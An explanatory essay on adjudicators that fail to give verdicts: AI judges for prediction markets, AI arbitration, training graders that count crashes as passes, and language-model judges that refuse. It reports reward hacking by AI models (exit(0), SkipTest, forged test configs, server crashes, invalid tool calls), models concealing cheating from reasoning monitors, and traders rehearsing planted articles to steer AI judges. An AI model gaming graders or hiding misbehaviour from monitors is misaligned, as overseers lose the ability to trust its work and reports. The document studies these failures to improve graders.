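Andrew Hall, a political economist at Stanford, argues for AI judges in a16z crypto's *How AI judges can scale prediction markets*. A market's creator would choose an exact model version and prompt and record both on a blockchain before trading opened. Traders could inspect them and stay away if they disliked the setup. When the market ended, the model would run with that prompt, and its output would determine who got paid. Nobody could change the rules midway, and the judge would have no bets of its own. Hall expects the model to make mistakes but thinks traders can allow for them as long as it is predictable.

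Predictability also helps someone who wants the AI judge to fail. A trader can run the same model with the same prompt, add a draft article that contradicts the official source, and record how often the model returns "cannot determine". They can then rewrite the article until it works and publish only that version. Kota puts the cost of UMA's bot at roughly half a cent per resolution, so a thousand rehearsals would cost about $5. A market's creator can test the question itself in the same way before committing to it, while the scammer on Augur had to guess how reporters would treat a mismatched expiry time.

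Rehearsals are imperfect because search results change before the market closes. It is also hard to plant a story in a major newspaper. Honest traders can rehearse too, then avoid markets where the judge often fails to give a ruling, but this protects only the traders who do it. Their ability to avoid these markets supports Hall's point about pricing.

Hall discusses planted stories and poisoned training data, but his list of limitations doesn't include a judge that gives no answer. This could happen without an attack, for example if the company running the chosen model withdrew it before the contract ended. The contract's creator would need to set the fallback rule at the same time as the prompt, or people would have to choose a rule after the bets were in.

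Gensyn's design combines a fixed AI judge with a token vote, and its mathematics shows why a non-answer could be hard to undo. The judge reports first, and voters can overturn the report if a share α of the votes goes against it. Let ε be the chance that the report is wrong. An attacker needs α of the votes to overturn a correct report, but only slightly more than 1 − α to protect a wrong one. Gensyn defines vulnerability as the larger of

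(1 − ε)(1 − α) and εα,

which is lowest when α = 1 − ε. If the judge is wrong 5% of the time, the best threshold is 95% and the vulnerability is 4.75%.

This depends on ε staying at 5%. If "cannot determine" counts as a wrong report when a true answer exists, and planted articles raise ε to 30% after the market opens, the vulnerability is 0.30 × 0.95, or 28.5%. Anyone with slightly more than 5% of the votes could keep the non-answer in place.

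Gensyn calls a judge neutral if its answer depends only on the truth and the state of the world, not on who has bet what. A planted article is part of the state of the world, so a trader can use one to steer a judge that still meets this definition. Gensyn treats corrupted sources as a separate problem for later work. It also accepts that models have "learnable error patterns" that make them easy to attack in advance, and recommends auditing them on past questions.

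### What "cannot determine" is worth

Suppose an AI judge has to settle whether two companies signed a merger agreement by June 30. A trader paid $100 for 1,000 Yes shares. One trade magazine reports a signing, but both companies deny it, so the trader now expects only a 4% chance of a Yes verdict, which makes the shares worth $40. The judge then returns "cannot determine".

| Fallback rule | Expected payout | Profit or loss on the $100 | Compared with a verdict |
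| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Even split | $500 | +$400 | +$460 |
| Refund of the purchase price | $100 | $0 | +$60 |
| Continued waiting, then a verdict | $40 | −$60 | $0, less the cost of the delay |
| Human vote with a 4% chance of Yes and 10% of an even split | $90 | −$10 | +$50 |

Under an even split, the trader could spend several hundred dollars making the record unclear and still profit. A refund is worth much less, but it lets them take back a bad bet. Even the seemingly neutral human vote favors the trader, since $50 of its $90 value comes from the chance that voters will split the pot. If voters could only choose Yes or No, with the same 4% chance of Yes, the vote would be worth $40, the same as the judge's verdict.

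The trader gains nothing by waiting here because no later event can change what the companies signed by June 30. Waiting can still benefit a patient buyer. Someone holding 1,000 No shares has about $960 tied up and may need the money, so the buyer could get those shares for $900 and collect the difference later.

### Platforms that already use AI resolvers

The live AI resolvers are on platforms smaller than Polymarket. Polymarket's documentation lists UMA and, for short-term price bets, an automatic Chainlink price feed, neither of which is an AI judge.

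PredictBase's *Market Resolution* says that AI agents settle its markets and alert an administrator to any they can't resolve. The platform cancels a market if the question was unclear, the source was missing or the evidence was inconclusive, and refunds everyone in full, including fees. The grounds for cancellation also include "the event did not happen". PredictBase probably means something like an abandoned match, but a losing Yes bettor could read it as a promise of a refund. The platform reports a 99.86% correctness rate for its combined AI and human process but doesn't explain how it counts cancelled markets.

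Gensyn's platform, Delphi, is closer to Hall's proposal. The Block's *a16z crypto-backed Gensyn launches Delphi, an AI-settled information markets platform* reports that a16z crypto, which published Hall's article, also invested in Gensyn. According to Gensyn's *Settling a Market*, the market's creator chooses the model and writes the settlement prompt at the start, then presses a button to settle the market after it closes. FalconX's *Innovations in Prediction Markets* explains that, for models that others can check, the creator also collects the data and adds it to the prompt. Anyone can repeat the computation, but repeating it doesn't show whether the data were true or complete. A creator with an interest in the outcome could leave out the document that would have settled the question.

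Gensyn claims only that people can trace a bad settlement to a particular prompt, model and run, not that its judge is infallible. Tracing would help after a suspicious non-answer, but traders would still need to know who gets paid. Delphi is also aimed at niche questions, which often have few independent sources.

Some prototypes write the fallback into their code. One hackathon project on Chainlink's website refunds everyone if the model returns INVALID or its confidence is below 80%. A losing trader could therefore get a refund by lowering the model's confidence from 82% to 79%, without changing its answer. Another prototype, Chainlink's *IGR*, uses two models and defaults to an even split among the possible results if they disagree.

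There seems to be no public account of a trader forcing an AI resolver into a non-answer, so for now this is only a possibility. Known and suspected manipulation has aimed at false verdicts. Gensyn describes a Polymarket bet on the temperature in Paris in April 2026 that relied on a single airport sensor. The sensor's readings disagreed with all other weather data for the city, and one trader made more than $21,000 on the result. The authorities began investigating whether someone had tampered with the sensor. Hall recommends using several sources to prevent this kind of attack. This makes a false verdict harder to get, but if the rules require the sources to agree, tampering with one of them can produce a non-answer instead.

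### AI in arbitration

In arbitration, the parties to a dispute agree to accept a private decision instead of going to court. The American Arbitration Association (AAA) launched an AI arbitrator in November 2025 for construction disputes with two parties and no live witnesses. The AAA's *Your Questions Answered About the AAA AI Arbitrator* describes the process, which both parties must opt into. They submit their documents and check the AI's summaries of their claims before it drafts a decision, called an award. A human arbitrator reviews the draft, revises it where necessary and issues the final award.

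A human arbitrator is involved in every case, so a failed AI draft needn't change who wins. A party that made the AI fail would still face an arbitrator with the same documents. But it could gain time, which matters to a company that owes money. In the AAA's early tests, the AI made cases 20% to 25% faster, and a party could undo some of that gain by repeatedly rejecting the AI's summary of its claims. It could get much the same delay by refusing to opt in.

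Removing the human would create a different problem. Bloomberg Government's *Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution* reports doubts about whether US courts would enforce an award that no person had approved. The losing party could then argue that the AI's completed decision did not count as a decision. Quinn Emanuel's *The AI Arbitrator* (2026) reports that the AAA's system had issued no awards as of March 2026, so there was no record yet of how parties behave under it.

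## Training graders that count a crash as a pass

AI models in training have forced the programs that grade their code into a non-answer, though no trader is publicly known to have done this to an AI resolver. In the best-documented case, a model that OpenAI was training began to end its test runs early, and the grader rewarded it as if every test had passed. The adjudicator in such cases is usually an ordinary test program, and the interested party is the model, which stands to gain a reward that shapes what it does next.

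### How a test run becomes a reward

Programming suits reinforcement learning because a computer can easily check the results. A developer gives the model a task and a set of *unit tests*, small programs that each run part of the submitted code and compare what it returns with the right answer. The model makes several attempts, and a grader runs the tests on each one, usually giving it 1 if all the tests pass and 0 otherwise. Researchers call this method *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* and the grader a *verifier*.

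When a program stops, it passes a small number, its *exit code*, to the program that started it. By convention, 0 means that there was no error and any other number means that something went wrong. Test runners, the programs that carry out the tests, follow this convention and finish with 0 if no test failed. A grader can therefore be very short:

```
code = run_tests_on(submission)
if code == 0:
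    reward = 1
else:
    reward = 0
```

This fails closed only for reported errors, which earn no reward. An exit code of 0 means only that the process ended without reporting an error, and that can happen before it has tested anything. The test runner has to run the submitted code to test it, often inside its own process, and code running inside a process can usually end it. A submission that contains `exit(0)`, which stops the process immediately with code 0, can therefore produce the same exit code as a perfect solution.

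A run that skips every test can also finish with exit code 0, because test runners don't normally count a skipped test as a failure. Programmers sometimes skip a test on purpose, for example when it needs hardware the current machine lacks, and in Python they can do so by raising an exception called `SkipTest`.

In the inequality from the first section, W and the fallback payoff N are now both 1, L is 0, and k is small because forcing a non-answer takes about one line of code. Forcing one is therefore the better choice unless the attempt is almost certain to pass. The remedy is to reward evidence that the tests passed, since an absence of failures is too easy to produce. A grader could keep a list of the tests it expects, record each result somewhere the submission can't write, and give 1 only if every test on the list ran and passed. An early exit or a skipped test would then leave a result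 missing and earn 0.

### Two exploits in an OpenAI training run

*Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, March 2025) describes a single training run in which both tricks appeared. The model came from the same family as OpenAI's o1 and o3-mini and was the company's most advanced at the time. It had to add features to existing code so that all the unit tests passed. In some attempts it called `exit(0)`, exploiting a bug that let it leave the environment before all the tests had run. In others it raised `SkipTest` from functions outside the testing framework, which skipped the evaluation.

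Each trick spread to nearly every training environment. An early exit doesn't depend on the task, so rewarding it in one environment makes it more likely in all the others. Most ways of cheating a grader work only on particular tasks. For example, the same model sometimes wrote empty stubs where the tests were weak, or found the reference solution in leftover files. OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) explains that staff patched the underlying bugs by hand after noticing each trick, and the rate of cheating then fell steeply.

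Baker and colleagues used GPT-4o to monitor the attempts during training and flag any that seemed to dodge the tests. When GPT-4o saw only the actions and final outputs of the model being trained, it caught 40% of the `exit(0)` attempts and 80% of the `SkipTest` ones. When it could also read the model's written reasoning, it caught 93% and 97%. The researchers spotted `exit(0)` at about the same time as the monitor did, but the monitor found `SkipTest` first.

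The monitor did well, though a much simpler check might have matched it. Baker and colleagues compared the monitor with a plain text search for the two commands, which found them easily once people knew what to look for. Counting the tests that passed in each run would presumably have revealed both tricks without that knowledge.

If such a monitor is part of the reward, so that the model loses points when its reasoning mentions cheating, the model can learn to hide its cheating. Baker and colleagues tried this penalty with a less advanced model that had permission to edit its own tests. At first, the model completed more tasks honestly. With more training, it went back to cheating but stopped mentioning it in its reasoning, so the monitor missed almost all of it. Skipping a test still earned the same reward, as long as the reasoning didn't mention it.

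### The same exploit in other models

Anthropic's November 2025 study of reward hacking, by MacDiarmid and colleagues, also used the early exit. *Reward hacking* means scoring well on the reward without doing the intended task. According to *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues, 2026), MacDiarmid and colleagues showed that training on coding tasks can turn a model's existing knowledge of test environments into reward hacking, and they also found misaligned reasoning behind final answers that looked safe.

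Hu and colleagues, mostly at Meta, then repeated the exercise on four open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. They trained the models on 1,461 hard programming problems with a leaky grader that could pass a program for exiting early. A strict grader checked the same submissions but had no effect on the reward. It loaded each solution in a separate process, called the required function itself and compared the returned value with the correct one. An early exit returned no value, so the strict grader counted it as a failure.

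In one version of the experiment, the model's instructions described the early exit and two other exploits. All four models learned to pass the leaky grader but almost never passed the strict one. Telling the models not to use the exploits delayed and reduced the cheating but didn't prevent it. In another version, the instructions didn't mention cheating, but the models had earlier read synthetic documents about how the test environment worked. All four again learned to cheat, with Gemma-3-12B and Llama-3.1-8B mainly exiting early.

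Those two models hid or disguised the exploit in their written reasoning in nearly every case, even though nobody had penalised them for admitting it. OpenAI's 93% detection rate for early exits may therefore not carry over to other models. But Hu and colleagues had given their models knowledge of the exploit beforehand, so the experiments are better evidence of how readily training reinforces an early exit than of how often a model would come up with one.

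Models that never trained against a faulty grader can also pick up the exploit from examples. Hu and colleagues showed other models five passing submissions from the Gemma model and gave them new problems. Gemini 3.1 Pro cheated in 28.0% of its own submissions and Claude Opus 4.7 in 15.2%, but GPT-5.5 in only 0.2%. A similar experiment with a different exploit, a configuration file that changed the test results, produced rates above 70% in the first two models. Hu and colleagues suggest that such a file looks like a normal part of a test setup, whereas a bare exit command has no obvious connection to the problem.

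### Crashed servers and overwhelmed judges

Graders have made related mistakes when testing finished models. Hamin and Edelman, of the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), searched the centre's old test logs for cheating. On an internal version of CVE-Bench, which tests whether AI agents can exploit known security flaws, the agent passed by crashing the target server in 4.80% of the logs. The figure is a lower bound because the search tool could have missed cases. On two other benchmarks, each kind of cheating they found appeared in at most 0.3% of logs.

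In an example from CAISI, GPT-4o had to exploit a particular flaw by sending a crafted request that would put a server into an endless loop. Instead, it sent the server an endless stream of random data until it went down. The grader checked whether the server had stopped responding, so it recorded a success. Strictly, this was a verdict rather than a non-answer, but the grader made the same mistake as one that trusts exit codes, because it checked for a result that was easy to produce without the intended exploit. The internal benchmark had only 15 tasks, and several models found the same loopholes in a few of them, so the 4.80% is better evidence about those tasks than about security tests in general.

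A language-model judge can fail less obviously, by approving material it can't make sense of. *Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of AI assistants in a simulated smartphone. The test's grader, which can also supply rewards for training, includes a language model that compares the assistant's message to the user with a correct one. When the researchers trained an assistant on search questions, it learned to fill its messages with longer and longer strings of template code. The judge passed one message that was supposed to name the contact with the most calendar events but contained a tangle of nested conditions and no name.

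Froger and colleagues write that these outputs "overwhelmed" the judge. A crash or an unreadable reply would have left a trace, but this judge returned an ordinary pass. The researchers fixed the problem by adding a separate, task-independent check on the style of the message. Their finished grader agreed with human labels on 98% of 450 test runs. That is a good result, but people chose those runs in advance, whereas the template code appeared only after training had started to reward it.

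An empty answer can have a similar effect. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of faulty graders, describes an experiment in which researchers trained a model against a judge that could only pass or fail each answer. On one set of mathematics problems, 5 of 10 training runs collapsed, mostly because the model converged on empty answers that the judge accepted. An empty answer contains no mistakes, so a judge that looks for them may pass it.

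Plenty of cheating happens when the grader returns a clear verdict. Buntz (2026), in *How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks*, reports that researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, built an agent that scored at or very near 100% on six benchmarks without solving any tasks. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) later explained in *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* how this can work on SWE-bench, a widely used coding test. The agent adds a nine-line configuration file, which the test runner loads automatically. The tests still run, but the file changes each reported result to a pass.

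That is a forged verdict, and a grader that only checked whether every test had reported a result would accept it. The same kind of configuration file can also force a non-answer, as in one of OpenAI's examples, where a model used one to skip every test. A grader therefore needs to verify that each test ran and that the submission couldn't alter the result. SWE-bench already restores its original test files before grading, so the models that CAISI caught editing those files gained nothing.

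### What an ungraded attempt should earn

Suppose a grader can tell that it has failed to grade an attempt. It still has to give the attempt some reward or leave it out, and this choice is the fallback rule. Many training methods compare attempts at the same task with one another. In the simplest version, the *advantage* of attempt i is

A_i = r_i − (average reward in the group),

where r_i is its own reward. Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. A popular method called GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the rewards in the group, which changes the size of these numbers but not their signs.

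Take a group of eight attempts, of which two are right, five are wrong and one is ungraded.

| Fallback rule | Group average | Right | Wrong | Ungraded |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Drop the attempt | 0.286 | +0.714 | −0.286 | 0 |
| Score it 0 | 0.25 | +0.75 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| Score it 0.5 | 0.3125 | +0.6875 | −0.3125 | +0.1875 |
| Score it 1 | 0.375 | +0.625 | −0.375 | +0.625 |

A score of 1 gives the ungraded attempt the same reward as a correct one. A score of 0.5, like the default score in the first section, also rewards the failure whenever fewer than half of the graded attempts are correct.

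The effect is largest on the hardest tasks. If the other seven attempts are all wrong, an ungraded attempt with a score of 1 has an advantage of +0.875, and training reinforces only the early exit. If the ungraded attempt had scored 0, every advantage would have been 0 and the model would have learned nothing from the task. This matches the earlier pattern in which parties with weak cases gain most from a non-answer.

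Dropping the ungraded attempt gives it no reward, but its advantage of 0 is still higher than the −0.286 for a wrong answer. Training makes wrong answers less likely but doesn't penalize ungraded attempts, so they make up a growing share of the model's failures.

This has happened in a real product. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how Cursor, which makes a coding tool, trains its model Composer on the reactions of real users. Composer often calls other tools, for example to read a file or run a command. The developers originally discarded any example with an invalid call, so Composer never received a negative reward for one and learned to make invalid calls on tasks where it was likely to fail. The developers fixed this by counting invalid calls as negative examples.

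Training can teach Composer to make broken calls on hard tasks without any planning by the model, although Jackson and colleagues write that it "figured out" the trick and used it deliberately. Composer's users each make their own request, so the developers presumably compare rewards across different tasks. A broken call then helps on a hard task, where the score would probably have been below average, but hurts on an easy task, where it gives up a good score.

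Composer also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because part of its reward depended on its edits and it couldn't lose points for code it hadn't written. This was harder to fix because clarifying questions are often useful. A rule that treated every question as a failure would have taught Composer to guess what users wanted. Jackson and colleagues noticed that Composer was editing less and changed the reward to stabilise the rate of edits.

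### When a zero punishes a good answer

A score of 0 removes the incentive to avoid grading, but it also penalizes attempts for failures they didn't cause, such as when a test machine runs out of memory, loses its network connection or misses a deadline because it is busy. If the ungraded attempt in the example was correct, a working grader would have given it an advantage of +0.625. A score of 0 gives it −0.25, so training makes a correct solution less likely.

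These failures do limited damage if they happen at random. If 10% of attempts fail for reasons unrelated to their content, right answers earn 0.9 on average and wrong answers still earn 0, so training continues in the right direction with a slightly weaker signal. If an outage affects all eight attempts, they all score 0 and every advantage is 0, which wastes computing time but doesn't teach the model anything false.

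Grader errors are worse when good attempts cause more of them than bad attempts do. *The CVE-Bench Grader Gap* (Bulanek, 2026) found this in the public version of CVE-Bench, the benchmark on which CAISI's models had crashed the servers. Some of the benchmark's graders crashed and returned an error page. The program that collected the results couldn't read the page as a verdict, so it recorded a failed attack.

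One of these crashes came from a *zombie*, a finished process that the operating system still lists. A successful attack can leave one behind. The grader crashed when it tried to measure the length of the zombie's command line, which didn't exist. Bulanek demonstrated this without an AI model. The benchmark's own reference attack passed on a clean server, but after Bulanek added one zombie, the grader crashed and the benchmark recorded a failure.

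A failed attack usually leaves the server undisturbed, so the grader works and correctly returns a fail. Crashes therefore mostly lower the scores of agents that achieved something. Bulanek founded a company that sells automated security testing, and so benefits if such agents look more capable, but anyone can repeat the demonstration. The size of the effect is unknown because Bulanek didn't calculate corrected scores. In training, counting crashes as fails would discourage attacks that disturb the server, including successful ones.

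Bulanek recommends giving a crash its own status and stopping the run so that someone can look at it. This is reasonable for a benchmark with 40 targets, but a training run may grade thousands of attempts an hour. A developer could instead rerun the grader on a fresh machine after each crash. A crash caused by a lost connection probably won't recur, but one caused by a submission that exits early will recur every time.

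Developers face the same choice when the length limit cuts off an answer. According to Gupta and Joshi, penalising these answers adds noise to the reward, because some were on the way to being right. Leaving them out of training helps when the limit is short but not when it is long. They don't give a reason, but a long limit probably cuts off fewer good answers, and the answers it does cut off are more likely to be rambling.

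### Random errors and errors a model can trigger

Most early research on faulty graders assumed that their errors were random. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out what training should do in that case. Let TPR be the share of right answers that the grader passes and FPR the share of wrong answers that it passes. Their difference,

J = TPR − FPR,

is how much more reward a right answer earns on average than a wrong one. If p is the model's chance of giving a wrong answer, training changes it at the rate

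dp/dt = −η (J/σ) p² (1 − p)²,

where η depends on the learning rate and σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. Everything on the right except J is positive, so J alone determines the direction. If J is above 0, wrong answers die out, and if it is below 0, they take over. A smaller positive J only slows the process down. Rad and colleagues found the predicted change of direction at J = 0 when they trained a small model to write Python with deliberately noisy rewards.

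By this measure, it hardly matters whether a grader scores its random crashes as 0 or 1. Suppose again that it crashes on 10% of attempts and is otherwise perfect. Scoring crashes as 0 gives a TPR of 0.9 and an FPR of 0, while scoring them as 1 gives a TPR of 1 and an FPR of 0.1, so J is 0.9 in both cases.

When the model can cause the crash, FPR depends on what the model does. A grader that passes one wrong answer in a thousand starts with a J of 0.999. If the model learns to exit early every time, every wrong answer passes, so FPR rises to 1 and J falls to 0. Every attempt then earns a reward of 1, so all the advantages are 0 and the model stops learning, even though its reward looks perfect.

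Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, tested such errors directly. They trained two models on sums with a correct grader and then introduced faults into it. Random errors mostly slowed training down. Other faults had a trigger, such as a word that made the grader pass any answer containing it. According to Gupta and Joshi, a model trained with the correct grader got 85.6% of its answers right, while training with the trigger word "Certainly" stalled at 64.3% and training with "python" fell to 0.6%.

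The two words did such different damage because they affected the rest of the answer differently. A model can write "Certainly!" and still do the sum properly, but to get the word "python" into its answers, the model started writing programs that it couldn't run and making up their output. Egashira and colleagues measure this with the *conditional advantage* of a trigger, which is the average advantage that a correct grader would have given to answers containing it. Common triggers with a negative value tended to cause a collapse, while rare ones tended to disappear during training because getting the sums right brought more reward.

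An early exit solves nothing, so its conditional advantage is negative whenever another attempt in the group is right. A rare, accidental crash might therefore disappear on its own even if the grader scores it as a pass, which makes the default score described in the first section less certain to cause trouble. But Egashira and colleagues chose sums that their models could learn to solve about 90% of the time, so honest attempts were often rewarded. On tasks that a model can hardly ever solve, another attempt in the group is rarely right, so an early exit is rarely penalized. Gupta and Joshi likewise conclude that models return to a failed exploit most readily when honest work is rarely rewarded. OpenAI's model was also skilled at programming and had presumably learned what `exit(0)` does, so it could produce the trigger on any task.

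Errors without a usable trigger seem much less harmful, even in real graders. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) examined training with weak tests that let some bad code through. These tests wrongly rewarded 8.82% of attempts, and nearly half of those attempts contained code that really was wrong. The share stayed flat during training, even in a follow-up twice as long. Weak tests accept a different mistake on each problem, so training has no single habit to reinforce, whereas an early exit works on every problem.

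### Why generous graders do more harm

A feature of an answer can also trigger a grader to fail good answers, but a model usually gains by avoiding that feature. Egashira and colleagues tried an extreme case in which the grader failed every answer written in English. At first almost nothing earned a reward. One of the two models then learned to answer in Chinese, and the other learned to insert repeated words that confused the language detector. Both got much better at math, though later than with a correct grader.

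This supports scoring ungraded attempts as 0 when the model can avoid the failure. The model then earns a reward only for an answer that is both right and gradable, which is what the developer wants. If the grader counts a crash as a pass, the model can earn the same reward without being right. But if the grader crashes on every problem of a certain type, the model can't avoid the failure, and a score of 0 leaves it with no way to learn that type.

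*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi et al., 2026) compared generous and harsh graders on a task where a program could calculate the true score exactly. A model had to explain why a security policy had allowed or blocked an action. One generous grader checked whether the model's reasons were enough to explain the decision but ignored irrelevant ones. The model learned to cite about eight factors when three were enough. The grader's score reached 0.940 while the true score fell from 0.731 to 0.667. Training with the exact score instead raised the true score to 0.871 on average.

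Arunkumar and colleagues also measured how often each grader preferred the worse of two answers. At the same rate of such mistakes, generous graders did 2.3 times as much damage as harsh ones. Generous graders also did more damage in repeat runs, but there were too few runs to establish how much more.

The evidence is less consistent for random errors. At a J of 0.3, the model trained by Rad and colleagues scored 16.0 when most of the errors were wrongful fails and 14.6 when most were wrongful passes, compared with 20.8 for a correct grader. But Arunkumar and colleagues cite an experiment on school mathematics problems in which random wrongful fails did more damage. Neither result applies well to crashes that a model can cause, because the danger there is that the error rate will rise during training.

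Correcting a generous grader from time to time may not be enough. Egashira and colleagues switched between a faulty grader and a correct one during training. Using the correct grader on one step in ten mostly solved the problem when the fault had only made the model stall, but they had to use it on every second step when the fault had caused a collapse. Even then, the models usually kept producing the trigger alongside their right answers, so the faulty grader would reward it whenever it was used again.

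Developers may also find it hard to tell that anything is wrong. In *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) proved that without other information about correctness, even a complete record of the tasks, answers and rewards can't show which passed answers are wrong, or whether any are. They recommend that people check a sample of the passed answers, and they show how to use the results to correct the training.

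A crash is easier to detect than most wrongful passes, because the grader can detect that it didn't finish. It discards that information when it records the crash only as a 1 or a 0. Gupta and Joshi ask researchers to report how often their graders receive invalid responses. A similar count of unfinished gradings, kept separately from the rewards, would help a developer see when early exits were starting to spread.

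## Language-model judges that refuse to give a verdict

When a language model grades answers in place of a test program, it can refuse to score some of them. Researchers usually publish the average of the scores it returned, which leaves out the refused answers. This matters most in safety testing, where the refused answers may be the most harmful ones.

### How a program gets a score from a judge

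A judge model usually receives a question, another model's answer and an instruction such as "Rate the answer from 1 to 10." A short program then searches the judge's reply for the score. In *Inside the Unfair Judge*, the program looks for a whole number from 1 to 10 just after "Score:", or at the start of the reply if the prompt doesn't ask for that word. The researchers cut off each reply after 16 tokens (words or pieces of words). The program failed to find a score in only a few of each judge's replies. In more than half of these, the judge had written the score in words or reached the token limit before giving one.

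A program can also extract the wrong verdict from a judge's reply. *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026) describes a program that searched each reply for "CORRECT" before searching for "INCORRECT". Because "INCORRECT" contains "CORRECT", every "INCORRECT" counted as correct, and a small model appeared to get 100% on trivia questions. The researchers knew this was impossible because they had read some of its wrong answers. They had saved the answers, so they only needed to fix the program and rerun the grading.

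Requiring a fixed output format prevents many of these failures. In *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026), the program could read only about 76% of one judge's free-text verdicts, but a fixed format raised the share to at least 99.8% for every judge. But *Evaluating Non-English Developer Support in Machine Learning for Software Engineering* (2026) found that judges of code comments sometimes returned correctly formatted replies with no content, which are harder to notice than unreadable ones.

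Some programs compare the probabilities that the model gives to the permitted labels as its first token, and take the likelier label as the verdict. They get a verdict even if the model was about to write something else, so a non-answer looks like an ordinary verdict, as with Kota's forced Yes or No answers on betting markets. *The First Token Is Not the Verdict* (2026) found that the first token was not a verdict on up to 49% of pairs, and that changing two characters in the answer format shifted the share of usable first tokens by 17 percentage points.

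The answers being tested can also be unreadable. MedVision tests how well models measure things in medical images, and its standard program accepts an answer only if it appears between two specified tags. MedVision's *LLM-judge output parsing* reports what happened when a language model reread all the responses to find answers in other formats.

| Task | Responses | Rejected by the strict program | Readable after the second reading |
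| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tumours and lesions | 43,938 | 23.0% | 89.7% |
| Angles and distances | 37,080 | 26.2% | 90.1% |
| Detection | 415,278 | 6.6% | 98.4% |

On the tumour task, the readable share for one model, Llama-3.2-11B, rose from 14.5% to 97.9%. MedVision calls this share "success", but it counts every answer the program found, whether or not it was right. The second reader never sees the image or the correct answer. It has to quote the sentence containing the answer, and the program takes the number from that quote, so the reader can't make one up. It also can't change an answer the strict program already found.

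### Refusals that the averages hid

Bellibatlu and colleagues tested whether 25 language-model judges gave the same verdict when the instruction was worded differently. In one task, the judges were asked to choose which of two passages about COVID-19 better answered a query. Claude Opus 4.7 refused 5.1% of these requests and Claude Haiku 4.5 refused none. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 249 of 1,000 calls, gave malformed replies to 168, and gave a verdict in the other 583.

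A program that counted both refusals and malformed replies as formatting errors would report an error rate of 41.7%, when the actual formatting-error rate was 22.4% of the 751 calls that Sonnet attempted. An operator who saw only the higher figure would probably rewrite the formatting instructions, which might reduce the malformed replies but would do little about the refusals. Companies also label refusals differently in their software, so a program that recognises only one company's label would report no refusals for the others.

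The way refusals are counted can reverse the meaning of a score. Bellibatlu and colleagues measure consistency as the share of pairs in which a judge gives the same verdict under two wordings. If a refusal counted as a verdict, a judge that refused everything would score a perfect 1.0. They therefore exclude pairs with a refusal and count a malformed reply as a disagreement.

Menezes, Cardoso and Porto (2026), in *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2*, compared their Brazilian-Portuguese model with others by having Claude score each answer from 1 to 10. Claude refused to score answers to two of the six safety questions, whichever model had answered and whatever the answer said. The program averaged the other four scores, and the report didn't show that any were missing. When the researchers searched their older reports, they found the same gap in all eight. Anthropic's system returns a refusal as an ordinary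 successful response, so there was no error message to alert them.

Two of the six scores are missing for each model, so we can't tell which would have the higher average on all six questions. On the four graded questions, the researchers' model averaged 9.00 and a rival, Tucano2-qwen, averaged 9.75. If the missing scores could be anything from 1 to 10, the full averages could be anywhere from 6.33 to 9.33 for the researchers' model and from 6.83 to 9.83 for Tucano2-qwen. On a separate test of 218 harmful requests, which didn't rely on Claude's scores, the researchers' model refused 97.2% and Tucano2-qwen refused 70.6%. The two results don't contradict each other, because that test measured how often a model refused, while Claude scored how good the responses were. The larger test is the better guide for anyone choosing the safer model.

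Using several judges reduces the damage from one refusal but doesn't remove it. In *Code as a Weapon*, Young and Moody (2026) asked five judges to sort 6,675 prompts by whether they requested working malicious code or only information. A label needed at least three votes. One judge was OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, and the company serving it blocked 123 of the prompts, 115 of which came from one collection of 520 harmful requests.

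The other four judges agreed on 109 of the blocked prompts, split three to one on 10, and split evenly on 4, which therefore got no label. According to the paper's text, no undecided prompt involved a block, but its tables show that all four did, as they must have, because five votes between two labels can't tie. Only these 4 of the 6,675 prompts were left undecided, but another 318 were decided by three votes to two, and losing one majority vote would have left any of them undecided too.

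A judge can also fail while returning a valid label. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) studied how often models refuse biology research questions. In one part of the study, three judges labelled each answer. One of them, Palmyra X5, called 1,335 of 2,298 answers (58.1%) "non-responsive", compared with 17.3% and 10.5% for the other two. The researchers read some of the affected answers and found long technical responses, so the label was plainly wrong.

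The scoring rule made this worse because it counted "non-responsive" as a refusal and gave that label priority when all three judges disagreed. If one judge said that a model had complied and another said that it had partly complied, Palmyra's mistake could therefore cause the answer to be counted as a refusal. Weidener and colleagues found the problem by comparing how often each judge used each label, which a count of missing verdicts wouldn't have revealed. They left the label out of the refusal count for that part of the study and published both versions.

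### The range that missing verdicts leave open

Suppose a judge reads 1,000 answers, gives no verdict on 80 and passes 552 of the other 920. The pass rate depends on how the 80 are counted.

| Treatment of the 80 answers | Calculation | Pass rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Drop them | 552 / 920 | 60.0% |
| Count them as failures | 552 / 1,000 | 55.2% |
| Count them as passes | 632 / 1,000 | 63.2% |

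If the 920 verdicts are right, the true pass rate is between 55.2% and 63.2%. This range is always as wide as the share of missing verdicts, here 8 percentage points. The 60% figure is right only if the ungraded answers would have passed at the same rate as the graded ones. If a second model had all 1,000 of its answers graded and passed 58%, nobody could tell from these numbers which model was better.

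A larger test doesn't solve this. For a result of 60% on 920 answers, the usual 95% margin of error is about 3.2 points either way. With 100 times as many answers, it falls to about 0.3, but the range caused by the missing verdicts stays at 8 points. A report that gives only the margin of error can therefore make the result look much more precise than it is.

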